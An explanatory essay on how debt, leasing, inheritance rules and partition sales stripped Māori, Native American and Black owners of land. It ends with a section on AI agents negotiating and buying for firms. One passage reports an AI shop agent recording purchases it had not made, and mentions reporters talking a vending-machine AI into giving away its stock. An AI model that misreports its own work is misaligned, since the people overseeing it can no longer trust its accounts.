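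If a survey cost a fifth of a block's value, as many did, then surveying 1,000 acres worth £1 an acre would cost £200. Owners with no cash would have had to sell about 200 acres to establish that they owned the other 800.

Court hearings added to owners' costs. Te Ara's *Māori Land Court* describes sittings that lasted for months, far from home for many of those attending. Owners paid for court fees, legal fees, travel and lodging, and had to buy food while their farms went untended. If they stayed away, the court might award their land to someone else. In 1891 a government commission under the lawyer William Lee Rees and the Māori politician James Carroll found that the cost of attending an 1882 sitting at Cambridge, in the Waikato, had used up the value of the land.

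Rees and Carroll recommended that officials prepare lists of owners and reports on tribal boundaries before each case. This might have made the hearings much shorter. But the government adopted few of their proposals, mainly because it wanted to open Māori land to settlers.

The government's lawyers now accept much of this account. In Crown Law's *Crown Closing Submissions in Relation to Issue 3* (2021), which concern the Taihape district in the central North Island, the Crown acknowledged that Māori had to use the court to protect their land from other claimants, that they sometimes had to sell land to pay the costs, and that official errors made some hearings longer. These admissions are more credible because the Crown was defending itself.

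An owner who sold land to pay for a survey agreed to the sale but had little choice about the survey. Store debts are harder to judge, because the customers had asked for at least some of the goods.

### The Heretaunga debts

The best-documented example is Heretaunga, a block of about 19,000 acres in Hawke's Bay where the city of Hastings now stands. *Hawke's Bay* (Cowie 1996), a working paper for the tribunal that hears Māori claims against the Crown, reconstructs the sale from evidence given to the 1873 commission. Under the ten-owner rule, the court had put ten people on the title. They leased the land to a group of settlers led by Thomas Tanner and shared the rent with their hapū, or kin groups. By early 1870 the lessees had bought the whole block.

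Most of the ten owed money to shops. Storekeepers did not want to open an account for every customer, so whole hapū bought goods on a chief's account. One of the chiefs, Henare Tomoana, also went into debt to supply 120 mounted men for a government campaign in 1869 against Te Kooti, a Māori leader at war with the Crown. Just before they left, a storekeeper named Fred Sutton served him with a writ for £1,000. When an official asked Sutton to wait, he replied that Henare might be shot and he might then lose his money.

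Henare offered Tanner his shares in four other blocks, but Tanner wanted Heretaunga. Henare's brother Karaitiana, the leading chief on the title, opposed any sale. But in December 1869 he signed an agreement to sell, by his own account to keep Henare out of gaol. Karaitiana then went to Auckland and asked the native minister to pay Henare's debts and recover the money from the rent. The minister refused. In March 1870 the buyers took Karaitiana to court to enforce the agreement, and he completed the sale.

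The buyers paid £19,920 in all, and at least £8,705 (44%) of that went to creditors. Some owners received almost no money, as Cowie's account of four of them shows.

| Owner | Price of the share | Money the owner received |
|---|---|---|
| Te Waka Kawatini | £1,000 | £15 |
| Tareha Te Moananui | £1,500 | £40, plus a carriage |
| Manaena Tini | £1,000 | £50 a year for ten years |
| Noa Huke | £1,000 | Nothing |

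At the price the buyers paid, selling less than half of the block would have covered the £8,705 of debts. But the owners held undivided shares, and Cowie found no sign that anyone treated splitting the block as a practical option. He also argues that the owners should have been able to refinance, giving up their rent for some years if necessary. He points out that they had raised only £1,500 by mortgaging Heretaunga, while Tanner raised £12,000 on his quarter of it immediately after the purchase.

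Refinancing might have been difficult even with a willing lender. The rents Cowie gives for six of the ten owners come to about £650 a year. That would have covered the interest on £8,705 at up to about 7.5%, but left nothing to repay the loan. The owners would have needed a low interest rate or the rents of the other four. Their hapū would also have gone without that income for years.

Store debts account for only part of the land lost in the area. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that negotiates settlements of historical Māori claims, reports in *Heretaunga Tamatea* that about 1.2 million of the district's 1.4 million acres had left Māori ownership by 1900, mostly through Crown purchases. It also accepts that some settlers gave credit and then used the debts to acquire shares.

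### Credit the owners wanted

In *General Report by the Chairman, Mr Justice Richmond*, the judge who chaired the 1873 commission defended most of the storekeepers. Richmond agreed that owners had made nearly all the sales he examined to settle existing debts, but he thought they had received value for them. He had an accountant check the books of two of the busiest dealers, and the results largely favoured them. He found no grossly inadequate prices. Most dealers had resold the land, for what they had paid or slightly more, to the settlers already leasing it. Karaitiana once received £10 an acre for a piece of rural land.

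The accounts partly support Richmond. Owners spent part of the Heretaunga mortgage on fencing, ploughs and horses, and £400 on a clubhouse in Napier. Two of them put some of their sale money into a flax-processing machine. Alcohol made up less than 9% of the spending in Sutton's account for the chief Paora Torotoro, which hardly fits the common picture of chiefs drinking away their land. Without credit, these owners would have waited years for some of the things they bought, and it would be patronising to assume that they didn't want them.

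One of the Māori commissioners, Wiremu Hikairo, reached the opposite conclusion in *Reports by Mr. Commissioner Hikairo and Mr. Commissioner Wheoro*. He wrote that storekeepers first gave credit and then asked for the land at a very low price, which owners accepted because they feared their debts. Buyers approached them one at a time, on roads, in pubs and in their bedrooms when they were ill. In other districts, according to Hikairo, a buyer called all the owners together, explained the terms and paid in front of everyone. If some refused, the owners divided the land between those who wanted to sell and those who did not.

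Richmond did not regard pressure from creditors as an objection to a sale, "because it can always be got rid of by paying the debt". That is true of a debtor with cash, but many of these owners could pay only by selling land, so paying the debt did not let them avoid a sale.

On Nozick's view, described earlier, an owner who sold to pay a tax was forced to sell, but one who sold to repay a freely chosen loan was not. The NZ Herald reported Karaitiana's complaint that creditors had threatened "extreme measures, both against person and land". If they were only threatening to use the ordinary law of debt, Nozick would presumably side with Richmond. But that reasoning covers only the person who borrowed. Richmond himself called it "a very serious grievance" that when the hapū had chosen one owner to represent everyone, a creditor could seize that owner's share for personal debts. Hapū members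 who had eaten the flour or used the ploughs had benefited from the debt, but they had not agreed to risk the land for it.

In the United States, too, some owners wanted to sell and applied for fee patents. But they did not need a fee patent to raise money. Soon after 1910 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs described a procedure in which the government sold restricted allotments to the highest bidder and credited the money to the owner. Officials kept a good deal of control over these sales, and some owners must have resented that. Still, the procedure let an owner sell one piece of land without making the rest taxable.

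### When a debt forces a sale

Four conditions together make a debt likely to force a sale on bad terms. One is that the owner can pay it only in money. A family that could pay its tax in grain, or by working on the county's roads, might keep its land through several years without cash.

Another is that the household's cash income stays too low. Let *Y* be its yearly cash income, *N* its necessary cash spending, *T* the tax, *D* its existing debt and *r* the interest rate. The debt grows whenever

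*Y* − *N* < *T* + *rD*.

In the example family's first year, the left side is $20 and the right side is $45. Each year of borrowing increases *D*, so the gap widens even if the tax never rises. The formula does not include the value of the land, so an owner can own valuable land and still be unable to pay.

The creditor must also be able to seize the land. A storekeeper could not take trust land for an unpaid bill, so he probably gave its owner less credit. In Hawke's Bay the threat of gaol had a similar effect to that of seizure, and Karaitiana gave way to protect his brother rather than to save his own share.

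The last condition, a shortage of buyers, mostly affects how much the owner loses. If many people had wanted the illustrative family's farm, the family could have sold it for close to $3,000, repaid the $153 and kept the rest. With only one or two buyers and a deadline, it might have had to accept whatever they offered.

Heretaunga had few buyers, partly because the lessees worked to keep others out. Two of the owners signed a trust that barred them from selling to anyone else. A rival bidder, James Stuart, sent the storekeeper R. D. Maney to Wellington to press Tareha Te Moananui, then a member of parliament, with summonses for debt until he sold. Tanner followed and won Maney over with a better offer. The bidders competed for the creditor's help at least as much as for the owner's consent. Tareha wanted £2,000 for his share but got £1,500, the most that Stuart had been willing to pay.

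Arihi, another of the ten, had two European trustees who refused to take less than £2,500 for her share and got that price. They agreed to sell because they saw little point in keeping one undivided share while Tanner's group bought the rest.

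## How leases and divided inheritances moved control

Thomas Tanner's group controlled Heretaunga as tenants before it owned any of the land. Leases also gave outsiders the use of a great deal of Native American land, often without a later sale. Inheritance took control from owners by dividing a title among dozens of relatives. Either none of them could decide what happened to the land, or any one of them could force a sale on the rest.

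### Leasing allotments

Congress first allowed allottees to lease their land in 1891, and only if "age or other disability" kept them from working it. Leases could run for three years for farming or grazing and ten for mining. The Indian Office interpreted "disability" broadly. Its 1893 instructions, which the Native Lands Advocacy Project summarises, covered the chronically ill but also every unmarried woman, however healthy, and any wife or widow with no husband or child able to farm.

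In 1894 Congress added "inability" as another ground for leasing and lengthened farm leases to five years. It removed the word in 1897 but put it back in 1900. That year the Commissioner of Indian Affairs complained that the word had made leasing "the rule and not the exception" on some reservations. The Indian Office's stated policy was much stricter. Another report by the Commissioner said that owners who could farm their land, or hire someone to do it, should not lease it at all.

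The secretary of the interior set the rules for these leases. The 1894 law also let officials lease out land whose owner they judged unable to work it, even without the owner's consent, so some leases were imposed. Others must have suited the owners, since a sick or elderly person got more from rent than from unused land.

By 1920, according to Schwartz, Native people had 72.7 million acres left, and white tenants were leasing 17.6 million of them, or about 24%. Native farmers cultivated 890,700 acres that year, about a twentieth of the area white tenants leased, although much of the leased land was probably pasture.

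The United States held legal title to a trust allotment, so an owner who leased it out gave up control and kept only the rent. Even the rent was uncertain, because it passed through accounts the government ran. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet landowner, sued on behalf of about 500,000 people who said they had not received everything their land had earned. The government eventually settled for more than $3 billion, less than half of which went to the owners.

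### From lease to sale

A long lease can also make a later sale more likely. Suppose an allotment is worth $3,200 and rents for $160 a year. A family that farms it would lose its livelihood by selling, but a family that has leased it out for ten years would lose only the rent, and may have no plough, no horses and no children who have learned to farm. If the family also owes $1,600 at 10%, its interest payments equal the rent, while a sale would clear the debt and leave $1,600 in cash. The most likely buyer is the tenant, who knows the soil and already has the equipment. Anyone else might have to wait for the lease to end.

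Leonard Carlson's economic model of allotment, which Schwartz describes, predicted that allotment would increase both leasing and sales to white people, and that Native farmers would build up less capital and learn farming more slowly. Carlson found that figures for 1900 to 1930 fitted these predictions. But the figures do not show that leased parcels sold sooner than others, and poor farming prospects may sometimes have led to leasing rather than resulted from it. Schwartz thinks many owners sensibly decided not to farm land that would never be profitable. Rent could also help a family pay its taxes and keep its land.

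Non-Native operators still do most of the farming on many reservations. In the 2017 farm census, they had 86% of the harvested cropland on 75 reservations and received 87% of the revenue from farm sales. Their share varies, as the 2022 figures in USDA's *American Indian Reservations* (2024) show.

| Reservation | Sales by all farms | Sales by Native-operated farms | Native-operated share |
|---|---|---|---|
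| Fort Hall, Idaho | $220.6 million | $1.3 million | 0.6% |
| Fort Berthold, North Dakota | $128.9 million | $12.4 million | 9.6% |
| Fort Peck, Montana | $187.5 million | $24.4 million | 13.0% |
| Pine Ridge, South Dakota | $73.1 million | $28.2 million | 38.6% |

At Fort Hall, Native-operated farms had about 1,100 of the 101,700 irrigated acres. At Pine Ridge, they had 85% of the reservation's farmland but less than a tenth of the crop sales, because they sold mostly livestock. On the Navajo Nation, Native people operated 13,498 of the 13,558 farms. Average sales were only about $10,000 a farm, compared with $1.35 million at Fort Hall, so outsiders had less reason to want the land.

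These figures reflect more than leasing. Some non-Native farmers own their land, often because an earlier owner received a fee patent and sold, and some farms extend beyond the reservation. The figures also count sales, not profits, and part of that money goes to Native landlords as rent. But USDA counts a farm as Native-operated if even one of its producers is Native, so the figures may overstate the Native share.

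### Sixty-four owners

When a landowner dies without a will, state law usually divides the property among the closest relatives. Suppose a 160-acre farm rents for $320 a year. Its owner has four children, each of them has four children, and so on, and nobody makes a will.

| Owners (illustrative) | Number | Each share | Yearly rent per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original owner | 1 | The whole | $320 |
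| Children | 4 | 1/4 | $80 |
| Grandchildren | 16 | 1/16 | $20 |
| Great-grandchildren | 64 | 1/64 | $5 |

A share of 1/64 is worth the same as 2.5 acres, but its owner has no particular 2.5 acres to fence or build on. All 64 people own the whole farm together, and many of them may never have met.

Real families divide land less evenly. *From Reconstruction to Deconstruction* (Mitchell 2000) describes 80 acres in Rankin County, Mississippi, that a Black farmer named John Brown bought in 1887. Brown died without a will in 1935. By 1978 the land had 77 owners, and the smallest share was 1/19,440.

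Divided trust land was very hard for its owners to use. The best-known example is Tract 1305, a 40-acre parcel that the US Supreme Court described in 1987. It was worth $8,000, earned $1,080 a year and had 439 owners. Two thirds of them received less than a dollar a year, and the owner of the smallest share was due one cent every 177 years. Until 1980, the Interior Department required every co-owner's consent even to physically divide such land.

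A co-owner of an allotment also has no right to live on it or farm it without a lease or the other owners' permission, whereas co-owners of ordinary land can almost always use it. The legal scholar Jessica Shoemaker describes this restriction in an article summarised in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country*. If the co-owners cannot agree, leasing to an outsider may be the only practical way to earn anything from the land. The tenant then decides what to grow, although the co-owners still own the land.

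Trust land could sometimes be sold, though. A 1902 law let heirs sell allotments they had inherited, and a 1910 law let the secretary of the interior sell the land if officials found the heirs incompetent. Since allotment ended in 1934, trust land has mostly stayed in Native ownership, but it has been hard to use. The total grew from 48 million acres in 1934 to nearly 56 million in 1997.

### How one share could force a sale

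Ordinary land divided among heirs in this way is called heirs' property. Any co-owner, however small their share, can sell it without asking the others or ask a court to end the joint ownership. The judge can then divide the land physically or order a partition sale, which means auctioning the whole property and splitting the money. Most state laws preferred physical division, but Mitchell found that by 2000 courts were ordering a sale in almost every case. In the Brown case, an heir with more than half the land asked for a physical division, but the court ordered a sale after a few of the others objected to the proposed boundaries.

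In one survey, almost three quarters of Black landowners who had inherited land without a will wrongly believed that it could be sold only if every co-owner agreed. Relatives who looked after the land also had reason to go to court, because someone who had paid the whole property tax for years often could not recover the other owners' shares of the tax until a court sold the property.

Speculators used these rules to buy land from families who did not want to sell. *Developers and Lawyers Use a Legal Maneuver to Strip Black Families*, an Associated Press investigation republished by The Authentic Voice, describes land traders who looked for heirs' property and bought small shares so they could force an auction. In a variation that predates most of these cases, lawyers who helped Mexican landowners confirm their titles after the Mexican-American War took a share of the land as their fee, then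 used it to demand partition.

Suppose the 64 heirs' farm is now worth $320,000, so each share is worth $5,000. A trader finds a cousin in another state who has never seen the farm and buys her share for $2,000. The trader then asks the court for a sale and wins the auction with a bid of $160,000. As a co-owner, the trader gets back 1/64 of that price, or $2,500. Leaving out legal costs, the trader has spent $159,500 on a $320,000 farm. The other 63 heirs each receive $2,500 for a share worth $5,000.

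The cousin agreed to sell her share, but none of the other owners agreed to a sale. New Zealand's ten-owner rule let ten people sell land that belonged to three hundred. Here, one person's sale of a 1/64 share was enough to put the whole farm up for auction, and she may not have known it would.

Supporters of partition sales argue that an auction is fair because relatives who care about the land can outbid strangers, and efficient because one large farm usually sells for more than 64 small pieces would. But a bid depends on how much money someone has as well as how much they want the land. To match the trader's bid, a cousin living on the farm would have to raise about $157,500, and banks rarely lend on a title shared among scattered relatives. In 1980 the Connecticut Supreme Court held that courts must consider the interests of all the co-owners as well as the money a sale would bring.

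The Authentic Voice's *With Help From Their White Lawyer, a Black Mississippi Family Loses* describes a case in which many of the heirs to a 158-acre farm never answered the court papers because they did not understand them or could not afford a lawyer. Three court-appointed commissioners recommended selling the farm, saying the soil varied too much to divide the land equally. One of them had done many land deals with timber companies and a property speculator.

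Divided ownership does not have to lead to such losses. In St Lucia, families also inherit land without wills, and the land ends up with many co-owners. But no owner can demand partition without everyone else's consent, and Mitchell reports that families have lost little land in this way. However, they have trouble borrowing against their land.

Heirs' property is especially common among Black families in the American South. A 1984 study estimated that it made up 41% of Black-owned land in the southeastern states. According to a presentation by Mitchell, 79% of Black Americans had no will, compared with 35% of white Americans. The gap was almost as wide among graduates, at 68% and 28%, which makes poverty a less likely explanation for the lack of wills. In 2000, before presenting these figures, Mitchell had suspected that poverty might explain it, since most poorer Americans of any race died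 without a will.

### Measuring the loss of Black farmland

Black families acquired about 15 million acres in the South between the end of slavery and 1910, almost entirely through private purchases. By 1997 Black farmers owned little more than 2 million acres. *Black Land Loss* (Francis, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the land lost between 1920 and 1997 would now be worth about $326 billion, including the income it could have earned.

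Members of the team explained in The New Republic that they used the Census of Agriculture to track how much farmland Black owners had in 17 states, adjusting for farmers the census had missed. They valued the lost acres at the land prices of the time, then added interest at a rate based on past returns on farmland.

Interest accounts for much of the result. At illustrative rates, the value of an acre worth $100 in 1950 would have grown over 70 years to about $1,560 at 4% or $3,040 at 5%, so one percentage point almost doubles the result.

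The acreage figures are also uncertain. The county figures for 1920 covered the land Black farmers worked, whether they owned or rented it, according to the online appendix to *Black Land Loss*. Francis and colleagues therefore applied national averages, under which about a quarter of that land belonged to farmers who owned their whole farm and a fifteenth to farmers who owned part of it. They left out the 1969 census because a switch to postal forms made it miss so many people.

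Other surveys' figures differ from the census and from each other. One survey found 6 million acres of Black-owned farmland in 1978, when the census found about 4 million. It also found 4 million acres of Black-owned land outside farms. A family that stopped farming but kept its land could drop out of the census without losing any land. Government surveys put Black-owned farmland at 2 million acres in 1988 and almost 8 million in 1999. Francis and colleagues find the 1999 figure hard to believe, given reports of continuing losses, but if it were right, the total loss would be much smaller.

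In other ways the estimate may be too low. It leaves out land lost before 1920, and it uses average returns even though some of the land was unusually fertile or later became expensive resorts. But it starts from the fall in total acreage, so it counts a farm sold freely at a good price the same way as one lost through fraud. The $326 billion therefore reflects all the land that left Black ownership, and does not show how much of it was taken unfairly.

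### What lay behind the legal forms

Many of the sales and foreclosures looked ordinary on paper. William Strider, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agent in Mississippi, delayed loans to Black farmers who had borrowed from his friend Norman Weathersby to buy equipment. Weathersby had required them to pledge their whole farms as security. When the government money did not arrive, they missed their payments and Weathersby took more than 700 acres in all, though a foreclosure record would show only that a borrower had failed to pay.

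James Beverly, a Virginia farmer, lost his land through a sale. USDA officials told him they would lend him money to build pig housing, so he bought the pigs and equipment. They then refused the loan. The pigs were useless without the housing, and he had to sell his property to settle his debt to the agency.

Some owners faced violence. *The Contemporary Relevance of Historic Black Land Loss* (Francis, Chelwa and colleagues, 2023) describes how six white men lynched Isaac Simmons, a Black minister and farmer in Mississippi, in 1944 because he would not give up land they thought had oil under it. A neighbour who heard of such a killing might sell quickly and for a low price, and the deed would still record a voluntary sale.

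Equal Justice Initiative's *One Million Black Families in the South Have Lost Their Farms* (2019), which summarises reporting by *The Atlantic*, concludes that most of these losses were legal in form but resulted mainly from illegal pressure. There is strong evidence that such pressure was widespread, including the US Commission on Civil Rights' findings of discrimination in farm programmes in 1965 and again in 1982. But one statistic in the summary is not enough on its own to show discrimination. In 1984 and 1985, USDA made emergency loans to nearly 16,000 farmers, of whom 209 (1.3%) were Black, which was roughly the Black share of all US farmers at the time. The figure could still reflect discrimination if Black farmers needed the loans more or had already been driven out.

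EWG's *Farm operators in the U.S. by race, 1900 to 1997*, a table of census figures, shows that the number of white farmers also fell, by 66% between 1920 and 1997, while the number of Black farmers fell by 98%. If Black farmers had declined at the same rate as white farmers, about 314,000 would have remained in 1997 instead of 18,451. This comparison measures the decline in farming better than the loss of land, because three quarters of Black farmers in 1920 were tenants who owned no land.

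Researchers disagree about the main cause. Breland's *Acres of Distrust* (2021) attributes many of the losses since 1950 to heirs' property and the people who exploited it. Francis and her co-authors wrote in The New Republic that the farm system created in the 1930s did the most damage. It paid large, mostly white landowners not to plant, and they used the money to buy machines, which small farmers could not afford to compete with. Mitchell, one of the co-authors, also wrote the leading work on partition sales, so the two explanations are presumably compatible.

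The evidence does not reliably show how many of the lost acres went through partition sales, tax sales or foreclosures. The most specific estimate comes from Edward Pennick of the Federation of Southern Cooperatives, who said in 1985 that half of the cases then reducing Black landownership involved partition sales. He was counting cases rather than acres, and may have missed people who sold quietly without contacting an organisation like his. Court records add little. Mitchell found only one published state decision that explicitly addressed a partition sale of Black-owned rural land, and The Urban News' *Equity Erased* reports that North Carolina has about 500 partition cases a year but does not record how many involve heirs' property.

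The categories also overlap. If officials refuse a farmer a loan, he may lose the farm to the bank or to the tax collector, depending on which bill he misses first. In a partition sale, by contrast, a family with no debts can lose its farm to a buyer who has broken no law. Ending loan discrimination would not have protected such a family, but changing the partition rules could have. Several states have changed them since 2011.

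## How AI agents buy, sign and bargain for firms

The traders who forced partition sales had to find distant cousins, write to them, agree a price and get a deed signed. A firm can now give much of this work to an AI agent. In 2026 one agent ran a shop in San Francisco, choosing the stock, setting the prices and picking the staff. A few months earlier, agents at the AI company Anthropic had sold employees' belongings to one another without asking anyone to approve a deal. Neither experiment involved land, but the rules that bind a firm to what its agent agrees also apply to land deals.

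### One purchase, from instruction to title

Suppose a farming company wants more orchards. Its directors authorise an AI agent to spend up to $1.3 million per orchard, and give it an email account, access to land records and software for signing documents. The agent finds an orchard and offers the owner $1 million. She asks for $1.4 million. After a week of messages they settle on $1.2 million, and the owner and the agent sign an electronic contract that nobody at the company has read.

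The company is now the buyer and owes the owner $1.2 million. If she changes her mind, it can sue her. To complete the sale, she signs a deed in front of a notary, the company pays, and the county records the company as the new owner. US deeds generally need only the seller's signature, so the company may not have to send anyone. If it borrows the money, someone must sign the mortgage on its behalf, and the lender will probably want to deal with a human officer.

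The company already has legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts and sue in its own name, so the software does not need it. If the directors replace the software, the company keeps the land. A law that denied legal personality to AI systems would therefore not stop this purchase.

### Why the contract binds the company

In the United States, the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, an "electronic agent" is any program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step, such as an ordinary online checkout.

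Under Section 14 of the Act, two such programs can form a contract between the people or companies using them. Massachusetts's version, *Section 14*, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with a human, such as when the orchard's owner clicks a button that she is free to ignore, knowing that the click will complete the sale.

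Under the Act, the company need not have intended to buy this particular orchard, because it supplied the necessary intention when it set up and used the program. Section 14 leaves mistakes and unfair terms to ordinary contract law. In New York, the federal E-SIGN Act leads to much the same result, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of case law that US judges often follow, reaches this result by a different route. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. A computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. The Restatement treats it as a tool of whoever uses it, and if it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the user bears the consequences as with any other tool. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in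 the eyes of the law, which makes it harder for a company to disown what the software agreed. (A human buyer might have lacked authority to sign, and the limits on authority raise separate questions.)

Software that decides for itself whom to approach and what to offer is less like a tool than a checkout page is. But if courts stopped treating such software as a tool, they would still need to hold someone responsible for the contract, most obviously the company that gave the instruction and receives the land.

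UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, published a newer model that other countries can adopt, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who used the system to take them, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed how to attribute those actions.

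An optional article limits the other party's ability to hold the user to an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose the farming company's agent adds a zero and offers $12 million for the orchard. The owner can see that something has gone wrong, so she probably could not hold the company to the price. If the agent instead offers $1.35 million, it exceeds the directors' limit, but the owner has no way of knowing that and can enforce the deal.

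Under Article 10, using an automated system does not normally excuse a party from obeying the law. A company whose agent lies to sellers cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that software wrote the letters. Businesses may also settle some of these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

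These rules give sellers some protection, because a company cannot keep its agent's good deals and reject the bad ones. They also make an agent's purchases valid even if it makes ten thousand of them and no human at the company looks at any. Settlers needed new statutes before they could buy Māori and Native American land from individual owners, but an AI-run firm does not, because most privately owned land can already be sold.

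### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market on 10 April 2026. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They gave a debit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit.

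Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and found painters and a muralist. It also advertised for staff and interviewed applicants. One worker got $24 an hour and two others got $22. When a reporter asked about the difference by email, Luna attributed it to experience.

People did the things that required a legal person or physical work. The founders signed the lease and, as SFist reported, helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. The staff open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters.

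It is hard to tell how much Luna ran. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most made without human input, with harder ones going to a "Board". But in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Felix Johnson, a clerk, said he felt almost as though he were running the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist. An agent's own account of its work needs checking. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another Andon agent that recorded purchases it had not made.

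Luna made many mistakes. It scheduled nobody for opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise. It also kept buying candles, and its scheduling errors later closed the shop for three days. The agent running Andon's café in Stockholm made similar mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

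Luna did better at holding to a price. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* describes a customer who tried and failed to bargain down the price of a $75 hoodie and find out the shop's margins. A local artist negotiated directly with Luna over which of her works the shop would display and on what terms. Reporters had persuaded the AI running an earlier vending machine, which Andon Labs helped set up, to give away its entire stock. Two anecdotes do not establish a trend, but the skill matters because a company could hardly let an agent buy land if any seller could talk it into paying far too much.

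The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, and by mid-September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, an average loss of about $8,000 a month. If Andon Labs and Anthropic are covering the rent separately, as Johnson's remarks to Axios suggest, the full cost is higher. The founders had not expected the shop to make much money.

In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, with much help from people. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

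In September Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its software that others can use to run their own organisations. The software has access to email, phones and banking. Pion was a research preview with a waiting list, so it is not yet much evidence of how many firms will hand over their decisions.

Andon Market comes close to being an AI-run firm, and its record so far suggests little threat to competing shops. But buying land might suit an agent better than running a boutique. Petersson says Andon's agents do best in simple businesses and with one task at a time, and making offers for one kind of farm within a set price range is a narrower task than predicting what San Francisco shoppers want. But a firm assembling land would have to conduct hundreds of negotiations at once, and parallel requests overwhelmed the Andon agent in Lichtenberg's account. The firm could give each negotiation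 its own agent, though something would still have to keep track of the total. Anthropic has also released much stronger models since Sonnet 4.6, so Luna's memory lapses are a poor guide to the mistakes a new agent would make.

### Unequal agents in Project Deal

Luna mostly dealt with people, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco, gave each a $100 budget, and had its Claude model interview them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person then got an agent with instructions based on their answers. The agents posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on the office messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading had begun.

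Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning people later handed over the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left a participant with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

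Because chance decided who got the weaker model, the mixed markets show what difference the model made.

| Outcome | Effect of having the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
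| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher, not statistically significant |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the stronger model gained about 13% as a seller and 12% as a buyer. The gap was much larger on some items. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Participants also rated the fairness of deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. The similar ratings are not very surprising, because someone judging a single deal sees a plausible price, such as $38 for a broken bike, and can't easily tell that a better negotiator would have got more.

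In a second test, with less clear results, participants ranked their outcomes from all four markets. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus outcome and 11 the Haiku outcome. That difference could easily be chance, but a test with so few people could also have missed a real preference. It is safer to say that many, rather than all, of the people with the weaker agent did not notice.

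Tougher instructions did not help much either. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant gain. If this held elsewhere, an owner could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to be firm. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that instructions affected results.

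All the participants were volunteers from one company, trading cheap goods with colleagues through one company's models, and some asked their agents to be nice. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate Opus agents' bargaining skill if those agents were better at finding promising trades. A 13% gap on the $1.2 million orchard would be about $160,000, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same percentage there. Unlike the goods in the experiment, an orchard is valuable enough for its owner to pay for a valuation and a lawyer.

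None of the participants faced a tax bill or a foreclosure. Neither Anthropic's market nor Andon's businesses tested agents in housing, lending, debt collection or the buying of tax liens, the areas closest to the historical cases. Their evidence on how well agents bargain against people is also only anecdotal, so we can't tell from it whether an agent would get more out of a frightened seller than a human buyer would.

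### Who can afford to wait

Economic theory gives some reason to expect that AI agents might bargain better for firms than human representatives do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys work on bargaining through representatives that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A person or firm often does better with a representative who is less desperate for a deal than they are. This is hard to arrange with human representatives because a firm cannot simply set how much an employee cares about closing a sale. It has much more freedom to choose the goals of its software.

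Owners could do the same, but a deadline can limit how long they hold out. Suppose a bank will foreclose on the orchard in 30 days. The owner's agent can refuse every offer below $1.2 million for 29 days, but on the last day it must take the best offer available or let the bank have the land. The company's agent loses very little by waiting, because it can buy another orchard. Better software would not remove the owner's deadline, although it might find her a new lender. Hadfield and Koh also warn that if both sides choose stubborn agents, they may miss deals that would have helped both.

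AI agents could help sellers by making it easier to find buyers. An owner's agent could send details of a farm to every likely buyer in the country in an afternoon, and more bidders would usually mean a higher price.

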